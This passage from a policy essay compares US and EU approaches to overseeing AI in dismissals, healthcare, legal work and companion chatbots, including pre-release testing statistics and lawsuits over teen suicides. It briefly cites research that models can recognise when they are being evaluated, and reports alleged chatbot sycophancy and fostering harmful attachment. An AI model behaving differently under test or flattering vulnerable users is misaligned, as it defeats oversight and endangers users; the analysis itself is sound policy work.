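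The reviewer can corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the score, or with other information such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews. If he cannot corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers, says a manager "will need to review" the personnel files and interviews, but the statute makes them optional. A reviewer could check that the worker's scan log matches her score and approve the dismissal without learning that the scanner was broken. The version before the Assembly committee in June had required an independent investigation, which would have made such an approval harder to defend.

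### The warehouse worker under both laws

Suppose her employer dismisses her on 1 September 2027, when both laws will be in force, and that her score was the main reason.

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Notice that the employer uses the software, possibly just a posting | A human must corroborate the decision; no notice to her |
| On 1 September | Nothing further | Separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result |
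| By 1 October | Description of the decision, the software's role and her rights | Nothing further |
| If she asks | Details of the software and its data; correction of factual errors; human review where commercially reasonable | A "meaningful, objective description" of her own data |
| What the reviewer must consider | Relevant, available primary evidence | The data behind the score, or other supporting information |
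| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor |

California's version is better for her if the reviewer does the job well, because she might never lose her job. In Colorado, she has already lost it when the review begins. The statute sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to pay her in the meantime. But if California's reviewer looks only at the scan log, SB 947 gives her no second review. She would have to spot the error in the description of her data and persuade the employer or the Labor Commissioner to act. California employers covered by the state's privacy law must also follow the privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in place.

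Colorado gives her a better chance of correcting the record. If the system logged her approved leave as idle time, she can demand a correction because that is a factual error. The faulty scanner's effects are harder to challenge, because the log accurately records what the scanner sent. The reviewer would need to see the maintenance records, and might not think to look unless she mentioned the fault. Neither state expressly requires the reviewer to hear from her, whereas Article 22 gives people in her position a right to state their view.

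The human reviewer in these laws is often less identifiable than this position requires. California's notice must include contact details for someone who can give the affected person more information, but that contact need not be the reviewer. In Colorado, the employer designates the reviewer, and the statute does not require the employer to tell the affected person the reviewer's name.

### What counts as influence, and what counts as review

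Legislators have to decide how much influence a tool must have before the duties begin. A low threshold would require paperwork even for spreadsheets, while a high one would let an employer avoid the duties by adding a second factor. Under Colorado's definition, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. An employer could argue that the manager would have dismissed the worker anyway, which is hard for outsiders to disprove. The attorney general may issue presumptions and "objective indicators" to settle such cases. One could be a presumption that a score influenced a dismissal whenever the manager saw it before deciding.

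Colorado also exempts software that only summarises or organises information for a human, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. This distinction made sense for older software, but a language model that condenses a worker's file to half a page also selects what to keep. If the summary omits a period of approved leave, it may influence the manager as much as a score would. The attorney general or the courts will have to decide whether such a summary contains an "inference".

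California defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so an employer might say that it relied mainly on a supervisor's evaluation, even though the supervisor wrote it with the productivity dashboard open. SB 947 partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", so an employer could argue that it does not cover dismissals. The wording is apparently left over from drafts that covered gig workers, whom platforms "deactivate".

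It is even harder to tell whether a review was meaningful. Records can show a reviewer's authority and training, but "does not default to the system output" describes a state of mind. Regulators could look at how often reviewers overturn the software. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred rests on bad data and the errors are independent. The chance that 400 recommendations contain no error is then about 2%, so a reviewer who approved all 400 has almost certainly approved a bad one. This inference depends on knowing the error rate, and neither statute requires the checks needed to measure it. Experiments give some reason to worry, since reviewers often accept outputs they should have questioned.

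### Employers' objections and the unions' reply

A coalition of trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed SB 947. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they said the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk uses of software. They expected high compliance costs and litigation over any misstep, and warned that the bill would discourage tools that can help combat bias. Governor Gavin Newsom had raised a similar concern when he vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. He objected to requiring notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limiting the use of customer ratings.

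The point about bias is the most serious, because adding a person may not make decisions fairer. A count of parcels applies the same measure to everyone, while a supervisor can excuse a friend's bad week and uphold a stranger's low score. However, the measure can itself be unfair, as it is when the software counts medical leave as idle time. An employer worried about favouritism could require reviewers to record why they departed from a score, and then compare those records across workers.

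The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, and its allies replied that employers could keep their software as long as a human checked dismissals and discipline. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions with no human input. ResumeBuilder is a website that sells help with résumés, so its survey is a weak basis for estimating how common the practice is. The unions also pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said speed quotas set by algorithm had led workers to skip bathroom breaks and safety measures. Human review of dismissals would do little about that, because the quotas harm workers who are still employed.

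Legislators gave employers much of what they wanted. Before the June hearing, they dropped workers' right to sue. Afterwards, they removed coverage of independent contractors, the independent investigation and a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour in employment decisions. Workers get a description of their data instead of a copy of the last 12 months' data. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would not trouble a large company, though CDF Labor Law notes that remedies can include reinstatement. These changes make both the objection about cost and the unions' claim that the law secures "independent corroboration" much weaker. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, described SB 947 and three related laws as a beginning, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

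### Clinicians who may disagree with the software

Hospitals already have licensed clinicians who answer for their decisions, so the law there should protect their judgement from the employer and the software. The National Nurses United account of AB 1979 quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, warning against relying "exclusively on A.I. to do things quicker and cheaper". The enacted law bans AI from performing licensed functions on its own. It also requires health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement whenever clinical decision support informs care. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that clinical decision support covers AI whose predictions or recommendations aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

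CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill would have barred facilities from basing a clinical decision "solely" on an AI system. The final law protects the clinician's ability to disagree, without requiring a separate review of every output. That avoids arguments over the word "solely", but a nurse with too many patients may not have time to question an alert, even with the right to do so. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version of the bill, lists the California Nurses Association as the sponsor and the board as neutral.

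A companion bill, AB 2575, would have given that right more protection, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters (2026), the bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who used their professional judgement in patient care. California already prevents companies from arguing that their AI caused harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software relieved them of liability. Without the bill, they can still try that argument. A court may reject it, but if it succeeded, the result would be the outcome Elish's term describes.

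### Lawyers who must check the work

On 30 September, Newsom also signed SB 574, California's law on lawyers' use of generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites as background "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on faulty AI output. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer may not "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. A lawyer who uses it must take reasonable steps to verify and correct its output, and must disclose its use to the court for all documents submitted. Lawyers may enter confidential information only into systems restricted to themselves and authorised people who are bound to protect it.

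The law also bars court filings from including any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". An earlier draft said "personally read and verified". Without "read", a lawyer who confirmed only that a case exists might claim to have complied, even if the case does not support the argument. The general duty to verify accuracy should cover that mistake, but it requires only reasonable steps. A filer who withdraws or corrects a challenged paper within 21 days can generally avoid sanctions under the provision.

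SB 574 does not define the practice of law, so it is unclear when help becomes delegation. The governor's announcement describes the law as banning "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. On that reading, a lawyer could have AI write a first draft and then revise it, but could not file the draft without revising it. The rule for arbitrators is stricter, because they may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI.

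The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body whose model rules most states adapt, had reached similar conclusions in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512 applies existing duties to generative AI without adding a special prohibition. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and they need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. Standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers may bill for time spent entering information and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

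The ABA's approach to checking is more flexible than California's rule on citations, because how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract in a large set. This makes human review practical for bulk work, but the assurance then comes partly from testing the tool.

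The tenant has no lawyer to do any of this. He signs his own filings, so a human is already formally in charge, but he may be unable to tell a sound defence from an invented one. A rule requiring human decisions protects the 15-year-old even less, because the chatbot answers within seconds and nobody reads the reply before she does. A counsellor could review conversations that the software flags as dangerous, but somebody would have to employ enough counsellors to have one on duty at one in the morning.

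## The case for testing and approving the system before it is used

Nobody can read a chatbot's reply before the distressed teenager does, so any checking has to happen before the company releases the chatbot. Supporters of testing and approval think AI systems should be judged on demonstrated performance. A drug company must convince a regulator that its drug works before selling it, and a law graduate usually has to pass a bar exam before representing anyone. Supporters say an AI system should likewise pass an examination by a body that did not build it, and then be limited to the uses that the examination covered.

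Testing before approval suits software partly because a company can give the same tested version to every user, whereas a licensing board has to examine lawyers one at a time. A test also gives developers a way to earn permission, while the Illinois therapy law would keep an AI therapist off the market even if it outperformed human therapists. But an exam result is weaker evidence about a language model than about a person, so a test has to sample the real work much more thoroughly than a bar exam does.

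### How the FDA treats mental health software

Under American law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely by the company's claims in labels and advertising. An app sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while an app sold as a way to unwind usually isn't, even if both run on the same model. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with treating disease. Under its "general wellness" policy, the FDA also does not apply its device rules to low-risk products for purposes such as managing stress.

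A company that does make a device has three main routes to the market. It can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or ask the FDA to create a category for a new kind of product with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which generally requires clinical trials. The maker of the first AI therapist would have no equivalent product, so it would probably have to run trials. Later competitors could claim equivalence to it at lower cost.

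No company has yet taken a generative AI therapist through this process. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, reports that in late September the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared narrower software, such as Motivista, which treats some symptoms of schizophrenia and is not conversational. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted replies, closed in 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that it closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

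In November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee about products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, according to its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then what would change if its maker sold it without a prescription or offered it to children. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened by explaining that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which include the one the girl is using.

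FDA (2026) followed in August with a non-binding discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. In it, the agency asks how to assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards. It sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that treated suicidal patients on its own would rank near the top on both measures. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the scheme but asks for refinements. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

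For now, a company that says its chatbot treats depression must pass FDA review, while a company that makes no such claim can offer a chatbot that holds much the same conversations without review. That gives companies a reason to avoid both the claim and the trials that would test it.

### Europe's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies systems by use. Its high-risk list includes software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, for scoring credit, for pricing life and health insurance, and for deciding who gets public benefits. The warehouse's productivity software would be on it. The list also includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a tenant write his defence. A chatbot that comforts teenagers is generally not high-risk either, unless its maker sells it as a medical device.

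The developer of a high-risk system must manage foreseeable risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The developer must also make the system "appropriately" accurate and tell customers how accurate it is. Before selling the system, the developer must check it against these requirements in a conformity assessment, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. An employer must inform workers before using the system and assign trained people to oversee it.

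For employment software in Europe, however, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. Developers must produce the evidence that supporters of testing want, but no independent examiner has to judge it and approve the product before it is used. A market regulator can investigate later.

The EU has also delayed the duties. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the listed uses and a year later to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that developers need to show compliance were running late. If the warehouse were in Europe and dismissed the worker on 1 September 2027, the high-risk duties would not apply for another three months.

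### California's Adam's Law

California's SB 1119 applies to "companion chatbots" regardless of any medical claims. The state defines these by their capacity to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so the term can cover general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold for companionship. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, it passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only American law that requires companion chatbots to undergo both a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and independent child-safety audits.

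Most of the duties in SB 1119 begin on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine which users are under 18, normally from an age bracket that the operating system or app store supplies, or give every user the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or materially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, record its test results for each kind of harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. But the company evaluates its own results, the law sets no minimum standard for them, and no official has to approve the release.

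By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The company must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, though it may provide memory to users aged 16 and over if it has effective controls. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, flattering the child excessively, feigning romantic interest or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. The chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device.

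For the girl, the most important part is the crisis protocol. The chatbot must refer her to a crisis service. If the company determines that she is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must also alert a parent whose account is linked to hers, give her a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or a similar line, or both. It can alert a parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to her, and it must tell her about the alert. The State Senate's press release lists notice to a parent as a requirement, but under the enacted text a company can offer the direct connection without alerting a parent.

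That choice protects her privacy, but it depends on her pressing the button. The law's time limits have no express exception for a child in crisis, so engineers would have to make sure the one-hour limit does not cut her off before she reaches someone.

The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out later. Further audits are due every two years, and before any major change that the company's own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. The auditor reports on whether the company has adopted and followed policies that meet the law, and on how the company tested its safeguards. The law does not require the auditor to hold any test conversations with the chatbot. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

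A child who suffers actual harm can sue if the company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful replies, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. They can seek damages, legal costs and a court order, though a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. They cannot sue over a missing risk assessment or audit. Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. The successive digests in CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts also included punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but legislators dropped both.

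### Verification that companies may choose

SB 1119 depends on competent auditors, and two other California laws from September 2026 are meant to supply them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a developer to pay its verifier as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

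Connecticut will start a pilot on 1 October 2027 with up to five verifiers of AI models. To become a verifier, an applicant must propose an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and the result a model must achieve, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026). The state's consumer protection commissioner then decides whether to approve the applicant. A verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment or intended use. The commissioner can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

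A verified company may use its verification as evidence when a private person sues it for injury or property damage, but only on the risks the verifier covered. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It can't use the evidence against the attorney general.

WilmerHale counts Virginia as a third state with such a law, but the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether a framework is feasible.

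Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this model, argues that governments lack the technical expertise to write detailed tests and that competing expert bodies can keep up with the technology. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who supports the Connecticut law, describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts check whether companies meet them. In Connecticut's pilot, though, the experts also draft much of the standard. Because developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. The threat of losing state approval discourages leniency only if the state notices it, which may happen only after someone has been hurt.

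### Permission under supervision

Utah and England have instead let particular providers start work under a regulator's supervision. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in which approved organisations may offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid. An office of the court sorts applicants by risk and treats software that gives legal advice without a lawyer's involvement as high risk. It also requires providers to report data on their services and on complaints.

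The office looks for three harms to clients: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. It has reported few complaints relative to the number of services, which is encouraging but weak evidence about quality. A tenant who loses his home because the software missed a defence may never learn that he had one, and so never complain. An experienced lawyer auditing the finished files would catch that error.

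Utah's HB 452, from 2025, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data and the use of their messages for advertising. A company can gain a defence against an accusation of practising therapy without a licence by filing a safety policy with the state and following it. To qualify, it must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed therapist would. This standard is unusually close to a pass mark, but the company runs the tests itself, and the law does not specify how to measure the risk of human therapy.

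In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most lawyers in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process, from a first reminder letter to the documents for trial. The regulator asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system is not allowed to propose case law, which removes the most obvious chance for it to fabricate a citation. It also needs the client's approval before each step.

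Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first, then only samples as confidence grew. The regulator promised close monitoring but announced no maximum error rate, so it based its approval more on the safeguards and the accountable people than on a measured result.

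A narrow scope makes a system like Garfield practical to approve, since small debt claims follow a fixed procedure and involve limited sums. Creditors may be the first to benefit from such systems. Garfield works only for the side making the claim, and a creditor with many similar invoices is an attractive customer in a way that a tenant with one unusual defence is not.

### What a test of crisis referral would need

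None of these regimes specifies how often a chatbot must handle the girl's conversation correctly. To set such a standard, a regulator would first have to define failure. It might count a conversation as a failure if the chatbot misses a clear sign of danger, supplies a method of suicide or agrees that nobody would miss her. It might also do so if the chatbot displays a hotline number and carries on as before when she replies that she won't call. Clinicians should score the transcripts without knowing which company made the chatbot.

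The regulator would then have to decide how many conversations to run. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent conversation, its chance of getting through $n$ conversations without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 conversations,

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

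A chatbot that has no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If it held 100,000 crisis conversations a year, that would mean up to about 1,000 failures. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

The table gives the chance that a system would pass if the regulator allowed no failures.

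| True failure rate | Chance of passing 300 conversations | Chance of passing 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |

A test of only 300 conversations, with no failures allowed, passes more than a fifth of systems that fail once in 200 conversations and rejects about a quarter of those that fail once in 1,000. Allowing one failure would make systems that rarely fail less likely to be rejected by bad luck, but the regulator would then need about 473 conversations to rule out a failure rate above 1%. The regulator would also have to restrict retakes, because a system that fails once in 100 conversations has about a 40% chance of passing the 300-conversation test at least once in ten attempts.

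These calculations assume that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Three hundred rewordings of "I want to die" are not independent, because a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Suppose the regulator wrote 30 scenarios and ran each ten times, and the results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The 300 conversations would then carry roughly as much information as 55 independent ones, and even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The scenarios need to vary in slang, language, age and how openly the teenager speaks. If the regulator wants the same assurance for Spanish speakers as for English speakers, each group needs its own full sample.

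Long conversations need separate tests. A model that fails in one reply out of 1,000 would probably pass a test of 300 single prompts. If its failures were independent, it would still have an 18% chance of failing at least once in a 200-reply conversation. Real failures may cluster late in a conversation, and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots did worse in longer conversations. The test should therefore score whole conversations, including some that start with homework and move to distressing subjects an hour later, and some that resume after several days with the chatbot's memory switched on.

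The pass mark also has to limit false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and a system detects 99% of those but also flags 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alerts would be genuine. That may be acceptable if each alert only asks the user whether she is safe. But if each one goes to a parent, many teenagers would lose their privacy because of a song lyric or a history essay, and parents might start ignoring the alerts. A regulator could therefore allow more false alarms when the system questions the user than when it alerts a parent.

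Utah's comparison with a licensed therapist is one way to set the acceptable rate of missed crises, but someone would have to test therapists on the same scenarios to find out how often they miss a crisis. A comparison with trained crisis-line staff would be closer to the help the girl could reach at one in the morning. A chatbot that matched them would still need a way to transfer her to a person.

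### Updates, realism, cost and scope

Developers can release a new model before an approval body has finished reviewing the old one, so a slow process could keep users on a worse version. But an update can also make a model worse, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing, so a regulator can't approve new versions automatically. The FDA already partly addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

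This works less well for a small company whose app runs on another firm's model, because it doesn't control the updates. The company would need a contract that keeps the tested version available until it has tested the next one. Much of the retesting could be automatic, with one model playing the teenager and another scoring the replies. Clinicians would need 500 hours to read 3,000 conversations at ten minutes each, so they could read them all for the first approval and only a random sample after minor updates. A change to the underlying model, the memory or the crisis filter should require the full test.

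Unrealistic tests are harder to fix. Actors and simulated teenagers behave more predictably than a frightened 15-year-old, and developers may train their models on a test once they know its contents. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that models can often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Secret, regularly replaced scenarios would help with the first two problems. The third makes it essential to monitor the system after release, with clinicians reviewing a sample of real crisis conversations under strict privacy rules. SB 1119 requires companies to accept incident reports from third parties, but most reports will come from people who noticed that something went wrong.

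Testing also costs money, which favours large companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records industry's objection that the bill would burden startups disproportionately. Legislators responded by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032. The exemption protects competition but leaves children less protected, since a small companion app can be as dangerous as a large one. The head of Character.AI, the service that Sewell Setzer used, said in 2025 that the company was on course for about $50 million in revenue that year. A company of that size would be exempt from the audit even if it accepted children as users, though it would still have to assess its own risks. Publicly funded testing, free to small developers, would relieve them of the cost without exempting them.

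The last objection is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use to approve. The FDA's approach depends on intended use, and the EU's largely does too. The EU closes part of the gap by shifting responsibility to whoever changes the system's purpose. An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its workers could take on the developer's duties for a high-risk system. But the girl uses her chatbot directly, so there is no employer or clinic to take on those duties.

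A regulator could still test a general-purpose chatbot on particular situations that its maker can foresee. SB 1119 moves in this direction by making companies assess harms to child users whatever they say the product is for. A regulator could require any chatbot open to teenagers to pass a crisis-referral test without certifying it as a therapist. For the tenant, a similar test could present eviction complaints from several states and check that the chatbot finds the deadline, cites only real authorities and refers him to legal aid when it is unsure. Passing would support a claim of competence in those eviction cases, but not in a custody dispute.

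## The case for making developers liable for harm

Because a test covers only the situations its writers thought of, supporters of liability would let a company release a chatbot or scoring system without prior approval and rely on courts to enforce its duty of care. They argue that the company knows its own system best, so it should choose the safeguards and pay damages if it chooses badly.

### Negligence and defective products

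A negligence claim has the same parts as a malpractice claim, except that the court asks what a reasonable company would have done instead of what a competent professional would have done. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden $B$ was smaller than the probability of the harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$:

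$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose a chatbot company could keep counsellors on duty overnight for $4 million a year, and they would prevent an average of one death every two years. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the counsellors would provide about $6.5 million in benefit a year, more than they cost, so the company would be negligent not to hire them. Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths overnight counsellors would prevent.

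The formula shows why supporters expect a duty of care to adapt better than detailed rules. When a safeguard gets cheaper, or a company learns that a harm is more common than it thought, the duty becomes more demanding without a new statute. SB 1119, by contrast, sets a default limit of one hour per session for children, and legislators would have to amend it if that limit proved wrong. But under a duty of care, a company learns exactly what was required only after a jury has decided, and juries in different states may disagree.

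Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, so even a careful company can be liable. A design defect is a danger built into every copy of the product. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts in many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a chatbot that keeps no memory of a child's low moods. A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger.

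Courts developed product-defect rules for objects such as cars and machine tools. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, often nobody can explain a generative model's outputs in the detail that traditional defect analysis requires. Plaintiffs therefore tend to challenge features that engineers chose deliberately, such as memory, because an engineer can explain why the company switched it on even if they can't explain a particular sentence in a conversation.

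### A proposed duty of care towards children

In *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), Allie Maloney, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. These companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, build and operate their products. They would also have to show reasonable care by evaluating the products' safety for minors and publishing the results.

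Maloney argues that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, and that companies can quietly drop safeguards they adopted voluntarily. She cites a finding that large AI companies had followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep children talking. According to leaked documents that Maloney cites, Meta trained its chatbots to start conversations unprompted so that users would keep coming back.

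Publishing test results would also help injured families in court. If a company knew from its own tests that its chatbot missed signs of danger and released it anyway, a jury would have good evidence of negligence. But a company that expects to see its results in court may choose easy tests, so the proposal would work better with a minimum testing standard. Maloney treats prevention as the first aim and lawsuits as a backstop. Her proposal concerns minors, so it would protect the 15-year-old but not the tenant or the warehouse worker.

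### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and had drawn Sewell into an intense, sexualised attachment that led to his death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

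Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. Judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, without a verdict on whether the design was defective.

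Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It hopes to sell the business and will shut the platform if no buyer offers to keep it running, according to its *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

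### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their lawyers called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Their central allegation about design, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, is that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations or send them to a human, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. They are suing for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

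In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. No court has decided between these accounts. Because the conversations continued, OpenAI's count, if correct, is relevant to whether displaying a referral is an adequate safeguard.

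In February 2026 a judge ordered the Raine case and eleven others to proceed together, over the Raines' objection, and paused them until a new judge took charge. The other families' petition, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features they consider defective, including memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. Five of the eight cases in the petition concern deaths, and those who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally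 responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

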